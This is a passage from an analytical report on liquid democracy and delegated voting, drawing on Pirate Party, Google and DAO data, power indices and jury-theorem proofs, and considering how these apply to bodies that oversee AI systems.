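Kling and colleagues then examined how the super-voters used their votes. They distinguish between potential power, the ability to decide a vote given how everyone else voted, and exercised power, which a delegate has when the result would have been different without their ballot. Suppose a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast, the other members cast 60 votes for it and 35 against, and a super-voter has 25 votes. Without the super-voter, the proposal fails with 63% approval. It passes with 71% if the super-voter approves it and fails with 50% if they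 reject it. The super-voter has potential power in either case, but exercises it only by approving.

Potential power grew roughly in proportion to voting weight, while exercised power grew much more slowly. On average, powerful delegates reversed the result in about a third of the votes they could have decided. When Kling and colleagues removed all delegated votes, 84.9% of the results stayed the same. They conclude that super-voters used their power wisely. They suggest that members chose their delegates responsibly, that public voting put social pressure on delegates, and that the threat of losing delegations restrained them.

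The evidence for restraint is weaker than it looks. In any vote that a delegate could decide, one of the two possible ballots reverses the result, so a delegate who tossed a coin would reverse it half the time. Reversing it a third of the time shows some restraint, but not much. The 84.9% figure also depends on the comparison. Removing the delegated votes shows what would have happened if none of the delegators had voted, rather than if they had all voted for themselves.

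Super-voters also approved more proposals than other members. In a statistical model fitted by Kling and colleagues, the chance of a yes vote rises from 69% for a person with a single vote to 76% for one with a weight of 100. Members who voted directly became more critical with experience. Their approval rate fell from about 80% on their first votes to below 50%, but when the votes that delegates cast for them are included, it levelled off at around 70%. Because proposals typically needed a two-thirds majority, Kling and colleagues argue that delegates prevented the party from getting stuck. A less favourable reading of the same results is that delegates helped to pass proposals that the most experienced direct voters would have rejected.

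These measures miss some kinds of influence. A member might drop a proposal because a super-voter is known to oppose it, or might copy the super-voter's public ballot. Gölz and colleagues add that a few super-voters who together hold enough votes may find it easier to make private deals than to win over the other members. In each case, the super-voter would appear to agree with the majority.

The stakes were also lower than they would be in an oversight body. According to Shareable's article *Liquid Democracy*, online results at the national level were advisory and the party made its binding decisions on paper ballots, partly because members who wanted anonymity blocked a change. Advisory votes give delegates less reason to abuse their power and outsiders less reason to buy votes. Kling and colleagues themselves warn that delegates may not always leave their power unused.

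Google tried liquid democracy for about three years. Hardt and Lopes (2015), in *Google Votes*, describe the system they built on the company's internal social network. The Register's *Google bods reform DEMOCRACY in coconut or vitamin water quandry* (2015) reports that employees could delegate their vote on cafeteria food and still keep their vote on computer equipment. The system's checks on accumulated power included a "Golden Rule", which AcaWiki's summary, *Google Votes*, describes as letting people who give away a vote see what the delegate does with it. This rule would still allow running totals to be hidden from newcomers, because a delegator needs to see the delegate's ballot but not how many other people chose the same delegate. The trial showed that a large company could run such a system on ordinary social-networking software, but a vote about drinks is weak evidence of how people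 use power when the result matters.

### Why weight is not the same as power

A person with twice as many votes does not necessarily have twice as much power. Kling and colleagues give the example of three voters who have 5, 4 and 1 votes and decide by majority. The voter with four votes is no more powerful than the voter with one, because either can form a majority with the first voter, but together they have only five of the ten votes, which is not a majority.

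The Banzhaf index measures a voter's power by going through every combination of yes and no votes that the others could cast and counting how often that voter's ballot decides the result. In the panel's first count, C has five votes, G has two, and H, I and J have one each, and a proposal needs six votes to pass. The four voters other than C can vote in 16 ways, and C's ballot is decisive in 15 of them, all except the one in which everyone else rejects the proposal. G, H, I and J are each decisive in only one of 16 combinations, when C approves and the other three reject, so G's second vote adds no power. C therefore has 15 of the 19 decisive ballots, or 79% of the power, with 50% of the votes.

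The Shapley index is based instead on every possible order in which voters could join a coalition one at a time. A voter's score is the share of those orders in which that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. C does this in every order except those where C joins first, which leaves four out of five orders, so C's score is 80%. The two indices are close here, though they can differ a great deal in large groups.

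When B votes directly, C's share of the votes falls from 50% to 30%, but C's share of the power falls from 79% to 34%.

| Voter | Votes, first count | Share of Banzhaf power | Votes if B votes directly | Share of Banzhaf power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5 | 79% | 3 | 34% |
| B | none | 0% | 2 | 20% |
| G | 2 | 5% | 2 | 20% |
| H, I and J, each | 1 | 5% | 1 | 9% |

G's share of the power rises from 5% to 20%, even though G casts no more votes than before. Small changes in weight can therefore have large effects on power, especially when one delegate is close to a majority.

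The Banzhaf index assumes that every voter is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. The Shapley index assumes that all voters have the same chance of voting yes, and that this chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Kling and colleagues compared both indices with the potential power they had measured in the Pirate Party and found that both underestimated the super-voters' power.

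The reason is that members tended to approve proposals, and the approval rate was often close to the required two-thirds. Suppose 600 people with one vote each vote alongside a delegate with 50 votes, so that a proposal needs 434 of the 650 votes. If the 600 vote at random, they will usually cast between 275 and 325 yes votes, too few for the delegate's 50 to change the result. If 70% of them approve, they cast 420 yes votes and the delegate decides the result. Kling and colleagues built a new index that assumes a shared approval rate, like the Shapley index, but takes the likely rates from the party's voting history. It came closest to the power they had measured, with a squared error of 0.63, compared with 0.90 for the Shapley index and 1.32 for the Banzhaf index.

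An oversight body cannot determine a delegate's power from the delegation graph alone. A delegate with 8% of the votes may decide many outcomes in a body whose votes are usually near the threshold, while a delegate with 30% may decide almost none in a body that nearly always agrees.

### Whether chains limit power

The indices above start with a final count of who voted. Before the vote, a delegate can't be sure how many votes they will have, because any delegator may still vote directly. Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues (2026) therefore propose in *Power in Liquid Democracy* to measure a delegate's influence by their expected voting weight, the average number of votes they would cast if each delegator sometimes does so.

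Let p be the chance that a delegator does not vote directly, and assume it is the same for everyone and that people decide independently. A vote that is one step away from C reaches C with probability p. A vote that is two steps away reaches C with probability p², because two people must stay away. In general,

expected weight = 1 + the sum of p^d over everyone whose chain leads to the delegate,

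where d is the number of steps. In the panel, B, D and E are one step from C, and A is two steps away. C's expected weight is therefore 1 + 3p + p². If delegators vote directly half of the time, this is 2.75, a little over half of the five votes in the first count. If they vote directly only 5% of the time, it is about 4.75.

The measure also gives some weight to people in the middle of a chain. B casts no ballot in the first count but could, and would then have an expected weight of 1 + p, or 1.5 when p is one half. Earlier measures of power in liquid democracy, which adapt the Banzhaf index, take too long to calculate for large groups. A computer can calculate expected weights quickly, so an oversight body could publish them before each vote.

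Grossi and colleagues use the formula to argue that chains limit power. A single chain of any length adds at most p + p² + p³ + …, which equals p/(1 − p). If people vote directly at least half of the time, that is no more than one extra vote. *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (Grossi and Nitsche, 2025) gives an example with 10,000 delegators who each vote directly half of the time. If they form one long chain, the person at the end expects to cast two votes. If they all delegate directly to one person, that person expects to cast 5,001. Grossi and Nitsche conclude that limiting chains could backfire, because members would delegate straight to a popular voter instead.

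Nitsche, whom openDemocracy interviewed about LiquidFeedback, co-founded the software, so he has an interest in defending chains. His arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on how often people vote, the shape of the network and what members would do if chains were banned.

When few people vote directly, the limit is much higher. By Grossi and Nitsche's figures, the person at the end of a very long chain expects two votes if members vote directly half of the time, 20 if they do so 5% of the time and 100 if they do so 1% of the time. They point out that 100 votes is still less than 1% of the votes in any system with more than 10,000 members. Among active Pirate Party members who had delegated, the median member voted on 42 of 3,565 issues, or about 1.2%, which would put the limit for one chain at about 85 votes. The true limit is probably lower, since many members were not active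 for the whole period and were interested in only some subjects.

A more serious problem is that real delegation graphs look like trees, in which many chains lead to the same person. The limit applies to each chain separately and doesn't restrict how many chains a delegate can have. The growth model of Gölz and colleagues provides a test, because its formula for the first member's weight is the same as the one for the expected weight of a person at the root of a randomly grown tree, with the probability of delegating, d, in place of p.

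| Chance that a delegator votes directly | C's expected weight in the panel | End of one endless chain | First of 10,000 members in a random tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.75 | 2 | 113 |
| 20% | 4.04 | 5 | about 1,700 |
| 5% | 4.75 | 20 | about 6,440 |
| 1% | 4.95 | 100 | about 9,160 |

If people vote directly half the time, the first member would hold only about 1% of the votes on average, which supports Grossi and colleagues. If people vote directly 5% of the time, the first member's average share rises to 64%, even though every newcomer picks a delegate at random. The share would probably be higher if newcomers favored popular delegates.

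Whether chains increase or reduce C's power also depends on what A would do without them. Without chains, A's vote could go no further than B. If A still delegated to B, C's expected weight would be 1 + 3p, or 2.5 when p is one half, so the chain adds a quarter of a vote. If A delegated directly to C instead, C's expected weight would be 1 + 4p, or 3, so the chain removes a quarter of a vote. Grossi and Nitsche assume that most people would switch to the popular delegate. This may well be true, but nobody has tested it, and members who chose B because they knew B personally might prefer to vote themselves or abstain.

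Finally, the formula assumes that people miss votes independently of one another. In practice they often miss the same ones, because the subject is obscure, the deadline is short or everyone is on holiday. Suppose A, B, D and E all miss the same half of the votes. A's vote then reaches C half of the time instead of a quarter, and the chain no longer reduces C's weight. C casts one vote in half of the decisions and five in the other half, never the average of three.

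For AI oversight bodies, the same delegations can therefore be harmless in one vote and decisive in the next. At the EU AI Board meeting where 26 of 27 states were represented, hardly any delegations would have taken effect, however they were arranged. A public vote in which one person in twenty takes part directly would fall near the bottom of the table. Even an expert panel could move toward the bottom when voting on an urgent order to halt a system, because members would have only hours to read the evidence and many would miss the vote at the same time. A body that calculates expected weights should calculate them separately for routine and urgent decisions, and also report the weight each delegate would have if none of their delegators turned up.

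## Delegated votes in blockchain organisations

DAOs keep the most complete public record of delegated voting, and their decisions involve real money. *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper (Born, Gati and colleagues, 2026), reports that DAO treasuries held about $21.5 billion in May 2023. Voting power in a DAO usually depends on how many tokens a person holds, so a few large holders can dominate it before anyone delegates. To learn from DAOs about AI oversight, we have to separate the effect of delegation from the effects of unequal ownership and low turnout.

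### How a DAO votes

Uniswap, a service for trading crypto-assets, has a typical process for delegated voting. Holders of its token, UNI, vote on changes to the service and on spending from a common treasury. According to Uniswap's developer guide, holders can vote only after delegating their tokens to an address, so those who want to vote themselves delegate to their own address. Holders who delegate to someone else still own their tokens and can sell them. The delegate controls only the votes, which the holder can withdraw.

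UNI holders usually begin with an informal online poll. A binding proposal then needs a sponsor with at least 1 million votes, their own or delegated, and includes the code that will carry it out. Voting opens after two days and lasts seven. To pass, a proposal needs a majority and a quorum of at least 40 million votes in favour, which is 4% of the one billion UNI originally issued. Two days later, anyone can trigger the code, and the change takes effect without an official having to sign it.

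These steps take at least 11 days, which would be far too slow for an urgent order to halt an AI system. A DAO can act faster, as MakerDAO, which manages a digital currency called DAI, has shown. Its binding proposals stay open until they gather enough votes, with no fixed voting period. In March 2023 the failure of Silicon Valley Bank shook USDC, a digital dollar that made up part of DAI's backing. MakerDAO's risk team proposed emergency limits, and members approved and enacted them within 48 hours, as Born and colleagues report. Having a specialist team ready to draft the measures helped.

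Researchers often call this system liquid democracy, but it lacks two of the usual features. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, note that delegates in DAOs cannot pass on the votes they receive. A holder who has delegated must also take the votes back before voting directly, whereas in LiquidFeedback a direct vote suspends the delegation automatically. DAOs therefore provide evidence about how people choose delegates and how votes become concentrated among them, but not about delegation chains.

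### Who delegates, and to whom

*What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?* (Hall and Miyazaki, 2024) is the broadest study of delegation in DAOs. It covers 18 DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain from 2021 to 2023, with more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. On average, holders delegated 17% of tokens to someone else. Delegates, defined as addresses to which at least one other address had delegated tokens, voted on only 33% of proposals on average.

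If delegates had voted a third of the time regardless of how many tokens they had been delegated, they would have voted with less than 6% of all tokens. The real figure is probably higher, because the average gives a delegate with one small supporter the same weight as one with thousands, and the more active delegates received more tokens. Even so, many holders who delegated were not represented in many decisions.

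Smaller holders delegated more often than larger ones. Supporters of delegation would hope for this, since a person with a few tokens has little reason to study proposals. Less encouragingly, Hall reports in *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, a companion article for the website of the investment firm a16z, that addresses that had voted more often in the past were also more likely to delegate. Delegation seems to have appealed mainly to people who were already taking part.

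Hall and Miyazaki take the preference for active delegates as a sign that token holders choose with some information. Receiving votes may also make delegates more active. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) cites a study which found that people become more engaged after others delegate to them. Either effect would produce the same link between activity and delegated votes.

Hall and Miyazaki found that websites where holders can compare delegates significantly increased both delegation and voting, which is the most useful finding for an oversight body. They compared the change in delegation after a DAO built such a site with the change over the same period in DAOs that had not, and attributed the difference to the site. In *Liquid Democracy*, Hall puts the rise in delegation at roughly 25%, which, if it is a relative increase, would take the average from 17% to about 21%.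 The website's own effect may be smaller, because the method cannot separate it from the effect of a recruitment drive launched at the same time.

Hall advises a16z's crypto research team, and a16z has a direct interest in how people judge delegation. Born and colleagues found that a16z was the top voter in Uniswap, with 100 delegators in December 2022 and 125 in May 2023. Hall discloses the role, and his results on participation are unflattering to DAOs, but his more reassuring interpretation of concentrated votes deserves closer scrutiny.

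### Ownership, delegation and turnout

Hall argues that even the most powerful delegates tend to hold only a small fraction of all tokens in circulation. They have a large share of the votes because most tokens go unvoted. The arithmetic is simple:

share of the votes cast = share of all tokens ÷ turnout,

where turnout is the percentage of all tokens that are voted. A delegate with 5% of all tokens casts 5% of the votes if everyone votes, but a third of them at 15% turnout, because 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33.

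The three causes could combine in a hypothetical DAO with 10,000 holders, one of whom owns 1% of all tokens and holds delegated votes for another 4%.

| Situation | This holder's share of the votes |
|---|---|
| All holders own the same amount, and all vote | 0.01% |
| The holder owns 1% of the tokens, and all vote | 1% |
| Others delegate a further 4% to the holder, and all vote | 5% |
| The same, but only 15% of tokens are voted | 33% |

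Unequal ownership multiplies the holder's share by 100, delegation by 5 and low turnout by about 6.7. In practice the last two effects overlap, because delegation also raises turnout. If the delegators would not otherwise have voted, turnout without delegation would be 11%, and the holder would cast 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%, of the votes.

Token ownership is very unequal in real DAOs. Born and colleagues studied Aave, Ampleforth, MakerDAO and Uniswap in late 2022 and May 2023, and found that the 100 largest addresses in each held more than 80% of the tokens. Pahari and colleagues used blockchain data from September 2025 to examine 48 DAOs, chosen for their large treasuries and recent votes. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power.

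Ownership figures can still overstate voting power, because some of the largest holders do not normally vote. In October 2022, addresses linked to Uniswap, which may belong to its treasury, founders or developers, held 43% of all UNI. Crypto exchanges also hold large amounts, much of it for customers. Binance, the largest exchange, registered UNI for voting in 2022, but withdrew after a public outcry and called the registration a mistake.

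In most DAOs, delegation affects the concentration of voting power less than token ownership does. Pahari and colleagues compared the ten most powerful voters' combined share of voting power with and without delegated votes. Delegation increased that share by more than five percentage points in a fifth of the DAOs, with the largest increase, 19.5 points, in Gitcoin. It made almost no difference in about 40% of the DAOs that allow it, often because few holders used it. The exception was 0x, the only DAO in the study where a holder can divide votes among several delegates, and where delegated votes were less concentrated than direct ones.

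Born and colleagues report that in Ampleforth, 20 top voters controlled 96% of all delegated tokens. But holders had delegated only 5% of the supply, so those voters controlled less than 5% of all tokens. In Uniswap, 18 top voters controlled a smaller share of the delegated tokens (52%) but a larger share of the supply (14.3%). Their roughly 109 million votes are more than the total now cast on a typical successful proposal.

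Delegation figures from different studies also measure different things. Born and colleagues report that 27% of UNI was delegated, but this may include tokens that holders delegated to themselves, which Uniswap requires before they can vote directly. In Messias and Ide's data, 92% of Uniswap's delegations were self-delegations, counted by address rather than by token. Hall and Miyazaki's 17% covers only votes delegated to others.

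Some concentration comes from a rule designed to protect DAOs. Fifteen of the 48 require holders to lock up, or stake, their tokens before they can vote, which deters outsiders from buying tokens for a single vote. Curve, a trading service, gives the most votes and income to holders who lock their tokens for four years. Many instead hand their tokens to a company, Convex, which locks them, passes on most of the income and issues a substitute that the holder can sell at any time, but the holder gives up the vote. Convex now controls 53% of the votes in Curve, and similar companies control 57% in Angle and 65% in Balancer.

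Convex is in effect a super-voter, though nobody chose it for its judgement. An oversight body has no tokens to lock up, but it could create a similar problem by making direct voting difficult. If members had to pass a long security check before voting on each confidential report, many might delegate to whoever already had clearance.

Turnout, the third cause, is low partly because many tokens never become eligible to vote. Of the 48 DAOs, 36 require holders to register their tokens first, and on average only 21% of outstanding tokens were registered in those DAOs. Outstanding tokens exclude those in the treasury and those not yet released to staff or investors. Exchanges and lending services hold some of the unregistered tokens and often cannot vote with them. With 21% registered, turnout cannot exceed 21%, so a delegate with 5% of outstanding tokens would have at least about 24% of the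 votes.

Conference slides for *Is there wisdom among the DAO Crowd* (2025), a study of MakerDAO's delegates, report that before October 2021 only 4.5% of tokens were voted on average, and the top voter cast 48% of the votes. By the formula above, that voter needed only about 2% of all tokens. The slides present these figures as background to the spread of delegation in DAOs, so delegation was meant to help with an existing concentration problem.

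In 2022 and 2023, when proposals risked missing the quorum, Uniswap tried to raise participation by delegating 10 million UNI from its treasury to a group of active delegates and 2.5 million to the Uniswap Foundation. A more recent proposal on the voting site Goverland would take these votes back, since successful proposals now attract about 75 million votes on average. At that turnout, the 12.5 million delegated votes are a sixth of the total. A body that appoints delegates to make up for low turnout can thus give them considerable power, and needs to set a date for taking it back.

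Hall is right that low turnout accounts for much of the power of large delegates, but that doesn't make their power harmless. People who don't usually vote could turn up to stop an abuse, which is the best argument for his more relaxed view, but they would have to notice the proposal, and in Uniswap they would have only the voting period to defeat it.

### Whether delegates share their delegators' interests

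A delegate with a third of the votes is less of a concern if the delegators would have voted the same way. Messias and Ide tried to test this by linking what people write in DAO forums to what they do on the blockchain. They collected discussions from 14 DAOs and matched usernames to addresses, keeping only reliable matches, which left 391 accounts with 15,259 posts. The language model GPT-5 mini extracted keywords from each post, and a clustering program sorted the accounts into five groups by interest, such as treasury management or running ENS, a naming service for blockchain addresses.

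Messias and Ide conclude that holders' delegations often do not match their stated priorities, but their evidence is weak. Their main text does not report how often delegators and their delegates fell into different groups, or how often they voted differently. The groups partly reflect which DAO people were discussing. The sizes given for four of the five groups add up to 391, which leaves nobody for the fifth. Forum posters are also probably more engaged than holders who delegate and then stop participating.

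Their data on concentration are more solid. One delegate controls more than half of the delegated votes in ENS, while it takes 13 to reach half in Compound and 16 in Uniswap. The ENS figure may not reflect popularity. Pahari and colleagues found that ENS had allowed treasury tokens to register for voting, so the largest delegate could be an account the organisation set up itself.

Fan, Shu and Xie (2025), in *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd*, reach a more favourable conclusion about MakerDAO. They studied both holders' delegations and delegates' votes, and found that holders recognise delegates who act in their interest and give them more votes. This evidence is more direct than forum posts, although it comes from one DAO with a long history and unusually technical decisions. Pirate Party members voted the same way as their future delegates slightly more often than chance would predict,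 which also suggests that people pay some attention when choosing delegates.

MakerDAO's token holders all benefit when the token's value rises, so they have a common standard for judging delegates. Citizens who disagree about how much risk to accept from AI would lack this advantage.

Owning tokens may also restrain powerful voters. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, a study of 570 DAOs from 2020 to 2024, models a large holder who can push through a proposal that benefits them but harms everyone else. The danger is greatest when the holder owns a middling share, enough to influence the vote cheaply but too little to bear most of the damage. Consistent with this prediction, the value of users' deposits grew more slowly where votes were more concentrated, and growth was lowest when the largest holder had an intermediate share. This evidence is correlational and concerns owners,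 not delegates, but the same reasoning suggests that a delegate who controls many votes and owns few tokens has even less to lose. The main restraint on such a delegate is the fear of losing delegations, which works only if delegators are watching.

### What applies when each member has one vote

The effect of unequal ownership disappears when everyone has one vote. To control 5% of the votes in a body of 10,000 people, a delegate has to persuade 499 others, whereas in a DAO persuading one rich holder could be enough. The finding that smaller holders delegate more also has no direct counterpart in such a body, and the problems with exchanges and staking companies are specific to tokens.

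Low turnout increases an active delegate's share of the vote just as much in any other body that counts only the votes cast. A delegate could then gain a large share through popularity alone, without unequal ownership. In Messias and Ide's data on ENS, 6,614 of the 115,600 addresses, or 5.7%, had delegated to the most popular delegate. If each address had one vote and turnout were 15%, that delegate would cast 38% of the votes. The example is only approximate because one person can have several addresses, but a public vote on AI could easily have turnout that low.

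Low turnout would not give delegates more power when the EU's scientific panel votes on a formal alert, because the alert needs a majority of all 60 members. A delegate with five votes would hold five of the 31 required, however many members stay away.

The poor attendance of DAO delegates is a warning for public votes, but probably matters less for expert panels. DAOs hold votes throughout the year, and anyone can become a delegate by receiving a token. A panel has few members, who know one another and would notice an absence. In a public vote, many delegates might accept votes from friends and then lose interest, as seems to happen in DAOs. A website that lists each delegate's attendance is a cheap way to help voters avoid delegates who often miss votes, and Hall and Miyazaki's results suggest it would also encourage more people to delegate. The site should not rank delegates by the number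 of votes they already have, as Tally, a popular site for DAO voters, does by default.

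## When delegating to experts makes a decision more accurate

Supporters of delegation expect it to improve decisions by moving votes from people who know little about a question to people who know more. But delegation also reduces the number of people whose judgement counts, and many moderately informed people can be more reliable together than one expert. For questions with a right answer, mathematicians have worked out fairly precisely when the extra knowledge outweighs the disadvantage of having fewer people decide.

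### The jury theorem

The usual model of accuracy defines a voter's competence as the probability of picking the correct one of two options. It also assumes that voters judge independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. If all voters have the same competence and it is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. This result is called the Condorcet jury theorem, after the French mathematician who studied such groups in 1785.

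Suppose each voter has a competence of 2/3 and votes independently. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right (a probability of 8/27) or exactly two are (12/27), which makes 74%. A majority of 11 voters is right 88% of the time, and a majority of 101 more than 99.9% of the time, because individual mistakes largely cancel out. Among 101 voters, usually about 67 vote correctly, give or take five, which is well above the 51 needed for a majority.

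By the same theorem, adding voters makes a majority less accurate when each voter is wrong more often than right. If each voter is right 45% of the time, a majority vote of 101 people is right only about 16% of the time. Independence matters as much as competence, because a hundred people who copy the same source are no more reliable than that source.

### One expert at the centre

In *Liquid Democracy*, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia show how delegating to a better-informed person can backfire. In their example, a star network, everyone knows one expert and nobody else. The expert is right with probability 4/5, and everyone else with probability 2/3. If they all delegate to the expert, only the expert's judgement counts, so the group is right 80% of the time however large it is. If they all vote directly, even a fairly small group is right more often than that.

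| People in the group, including the expert | All vote directly | All delegate to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 80% |
| 11 | 90% | 80% |
| 101 | more than 99.9% | 80% |

Delegating to an expert who is right more often looks sensible for each voter, but it does harm when everyone does it. If the expert's odds of being right are 4 to 1 and an ordinary voter's are 2 to 1, two ordinary voters who independently agree have combined odds of 2 × 2, or 4 to 1. The expert's judgment therefore deserves exactly as much weight as theirs together. But if everyone in a group of 101 delegates to the expert, the expert casts all 101 votes.

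### Why no local rule is safe on every network

Kahng and colleagues measure the effect of delegation by its gain:

gain = P(correct with delegation) − P(correct with direct voting).

They set two requirements for a delegation rule. Positive gain means that at every large group size, delegation improves accuracy by at least some fixed amount on at least one network. This requirement is very weak and excludes little more than direct voting. Do no harm is much stricter because it covers every network. For any loss one is willing to accept, however small, there must be a group size beyond which delegation never causes a larger loss.

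The model's assumptions favor delegation, because voters delegate only to people they know who are more competent than they are by at least a set margin. A delegation rule is local if each voter's choice depends only on whom that voter knows and which of those people are more competent by that margin. Liquid democracy normally works this way, since members choose their own delegates and nobody coordinates them. Kahng and colleagues prove that no local rule can meet both requirements.

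The proof builds a network that defeats any given rule. A rule with positive gain must sometimes make people delegate. Say that it makes a voter delegate 30% of the time when the voter knows ten people, three of them clearly more competent. Now imagine thousands of voters in exactly this position who all know the same three experts. The rule cannot tell them apart, so about 30% of them delegate to those three. Then add thousands of voters who have no connections, and choose their competence so that direct voting would give a narrow but reliable majority for the correct option. The delegated votes are enough to overturn this majority if all three experts are wrong. With k experts of competence p, that happens with probability

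(1 − p)^k,

which stays the same however large the group is.

The loss depends on how many experts the voters share. If the required margin is 0.1, the experts in the proof have a competence of 0.55, so the loss approaches 45 percentage points with one shared expert and 9 with three. The theorem shows that harmful networks exist for every local rule, but not that they are common.

Caragiannis and Micha (2019), in *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy*, show the difficulty in a simpler network made up of a guru, followers who can delegate only to the guru, and partisans whose votes never change. For illustration, suppose 100 followers are each right 60% of the time and the guru is right 70% of the time. The followers do not know how the partisans are split. Under one possible split, the correct option can win only if the guru and all 100 followers vote for it. Under the other,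 it needs only 45 of those 101 votes.

| | Needs all 101 votes | Needs 45 of 101 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Followers all vote directly | almost 0% | 99.9% |
| Half of the followers delegate | almost 0% | 70% |
| Followers all delegate | 70% | 70% |

Followers should all delegate in the first case and all vote in the second, but a local rule must treat the two cases alike because they look the same to followers. Caragiannis and Micha prove that every local rule has a network on which it is less accurate than having all followers delegate or all vote, whichever is better, by nearly one half minus the margin. When the margin is small, the loss is almost 50 percentage points.

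Kahng and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, someone who can see the whole network can satisfy both requirements by limiting each delegate's weight. Other researchers have asked whether harmful networks are likely to occur.

### When choices spread out

In practice, people can delegate to experts they have heard of but never met. *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) therefore lets every voter delegate to anyone in the group. It proves that, with high probability, delegation does no harm under two conditions. The largest number of votes held by one person must become a negligible share of the total as the group grows, and delegation must raise the average competence behind each vote by a fixed amount.

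They show that three patterns of delegation meet these conditions. In the first, everyone is equally likely to delegate and picks at random among people more competent than themselves. In the second, less competent voters are more likely to delegate, but they choose at random from everyone. In the third and most realistic, everyone is equally likely to delegate and may pick anyone, but is somewhat more likely to pick more competent people.

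The second pattern shows that delegation can raise average competence even when voters choose delegates at random, because the people who know least are the most likely to delegate. In this pattern and the most realistic one, the largest voting weight held by any one person grows no faster than the logarithm of the group's size, which rises by a fixed amount each time the group grows tenfold.

Votes concentrate more when voters delegate only to people more competent than themselves, because each delegation then passes votes to someone more competent. The most competent person's weight grows in the same way as the first member's in the random trees of Gölz and colleagues. In those trees, the first member holds on average 64% of the votes in a group of 10,000 if 95% of members delegate. That share shrinks as the group grows, as the theorem requires, but it would fall to 1% only in a group of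 about 10^40 people. The theorem therefore offers little reassurance unless many people vote directly.

The model of Halpern and colleagues assumes that popularity does not affect whom people choose as a delegate. If people can see who holds delegations and are drawn strongly enough to popular delegates, as in the simulations where the exponent h was above 1, one delegate can collect most of the delegations, and the largest weight doesn't become negligible. Their defence of delegation therefore works better for a body that keeps running totals hidden.

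Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *When is Liquid Democracy Possible?*, return to members who delegate only to people they know, and ask which networks are safe. They focus on how many independent judgements are left after delegation. If n people vote and nobody casts more than w votes, the number of correct votes typically differs from its average by no more than about

½ × √(n × w).

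For example, 10,000 people with a competence of 0.6 will cast about 6,000 correct votes on average, 1,000 more than the 5,000 that make up half. If everyone votes directly, the standard deviation is about 50 votes, so the majority is practically certain to be right. If 100 delegates cast 100 votes each, the standard deviation grows to about 500, and if ten delegates cast 1,000 each, it exceeds the 1,000-vote margin.

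| Delegates with equal weight, each with a competence of 0.6 | Votes each casts | Probability that the decision is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | almost 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 98% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 73% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 60% |

Ten delegates would need a competence of about 0.8 to match a hundred delegates with 0.6.

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that simple local delegation rules do no harm when everyone knows everyone, or when the network is random and all members have the same number of contacts. The rules also do no harm when there is a suitable limit on the number of contacts anyone has, or when everyone has many contacts and delegates only if at least two-thirds of them are clearly more competent. These last two results require that no member be almost certain to be right or almost certain to be wrong. All these networks lack hubs, people with far more connections than others.

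Chatterjee and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether real social networks meet their conditions. Many probably do not, because some people are much better known than others. Most AI safety researchers know of the same few prominent scientists, so their network looks more like a star than like the random networks in the theorem. A panel whose members all know one another well comes closer to meeting the conditions, but the theorems describe what happens as groups grow, and a panel of nine or 60 may be too small for them to apply.

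### When the best-informed delegate is the wrong choice

The theorems so far assume that votes should go to more competent people. Caragiannis and Micha question this assumption too. Suppose 1,001 people vote, and 500 of them are always wrong, so the other 501 must all be right for the correct option to win. Of these, 500 are right 99% of the time, and one, whom the other 500 all know, is right 98% of the time. If all 501 vote directly, the correct option wins only about 0.6% of the time. If the 500 delegate to the slightly less competent voter, it wins 98% of the time.

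Their smaller example is closer to a committee. It has five voters, one of whom is always right. The others are right with probability 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Direct voting gives the correct result 79.5% of the time. If the 0.6 voter and one of the 0.5 voters both delegate to the 0.7 voter, that delegate holds three of the five votes, and the group is right only 70% of the time. In the best arrangement, one 0.5 voter delegates to the 0.7 voter and the 0.6 voter delegates to the other 0.5 voter. The two delegates then cast two votes each. Because the fifth voter is always right, the group is correct if either delegate is, which happens 85% of the time.

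Caragiannis and Micha prove that finding the best arrangement of delegations is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, and computer scientists believe that none exists. This holds even for a planner who knows the whole network and everyone's competence, and who only needs to estimate the best achievable probability of a correct decision to within 1/16. Caragiannis and Micha ask why voters who act separately should find good delegations if a central planner can't.

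Butterworth and Booth (2023) reply directly in *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* that liquid democracy doesn't need the best arrangement, only one that does better than the system it replaces. If there are enough delegates with competences above one half, and each delegate's weight is limited, the jury theorem makes a correct result nearly certain anyway. This is a good answer for a large electorate. For a small panel, the hardness result matters little because a computer can check every arrangement. Nine members who can each vote or choose one of eight colleagues have about 387 million possible arrangements, but finding the best one requires somebody to know how competent each member is.

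Caragiannis and Micha also doubt that people who are badly wrong will choose delegates who are right. Someone with a competence of 0.1 is, in effect, 90% confident in the wrong answer, so a person with a competence of 0.7 will seem misinformed to them. Butterworth and Booth answer that most people delegate long before a question comes up, based on trust and reputation, so they have no opinion for the delegate to contradict. They estimate that about 90% of delegations are of this kind, but they extrapolate this from the German Pirate Party, where about 10% of registered users stayed active. Experiments, rather than either side's intuition, should settle how well people choose delegates.

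Butterworth and Booth add that the harmful examples involve small groups with concentrated power, which look more like a government cabinet than a mass electorate. That strengthens the case for liquid democracy in a large party, but an expert panel on AI is much closer to a cabinet.

### A panel of nine

A small panel can calculate the trade-off exactly. Suppose three of nine members are specialists with a competence of 0.8, the other six have 0.65, and all nine judge independently. With equal votes, the panel is right 90.4% of the time. If each specialist receives two delegations, the three of them cast three votes each and are right when at least two of them are:

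0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

So delegation makes the panel slightly worse, even though every vote went to a more competent member.

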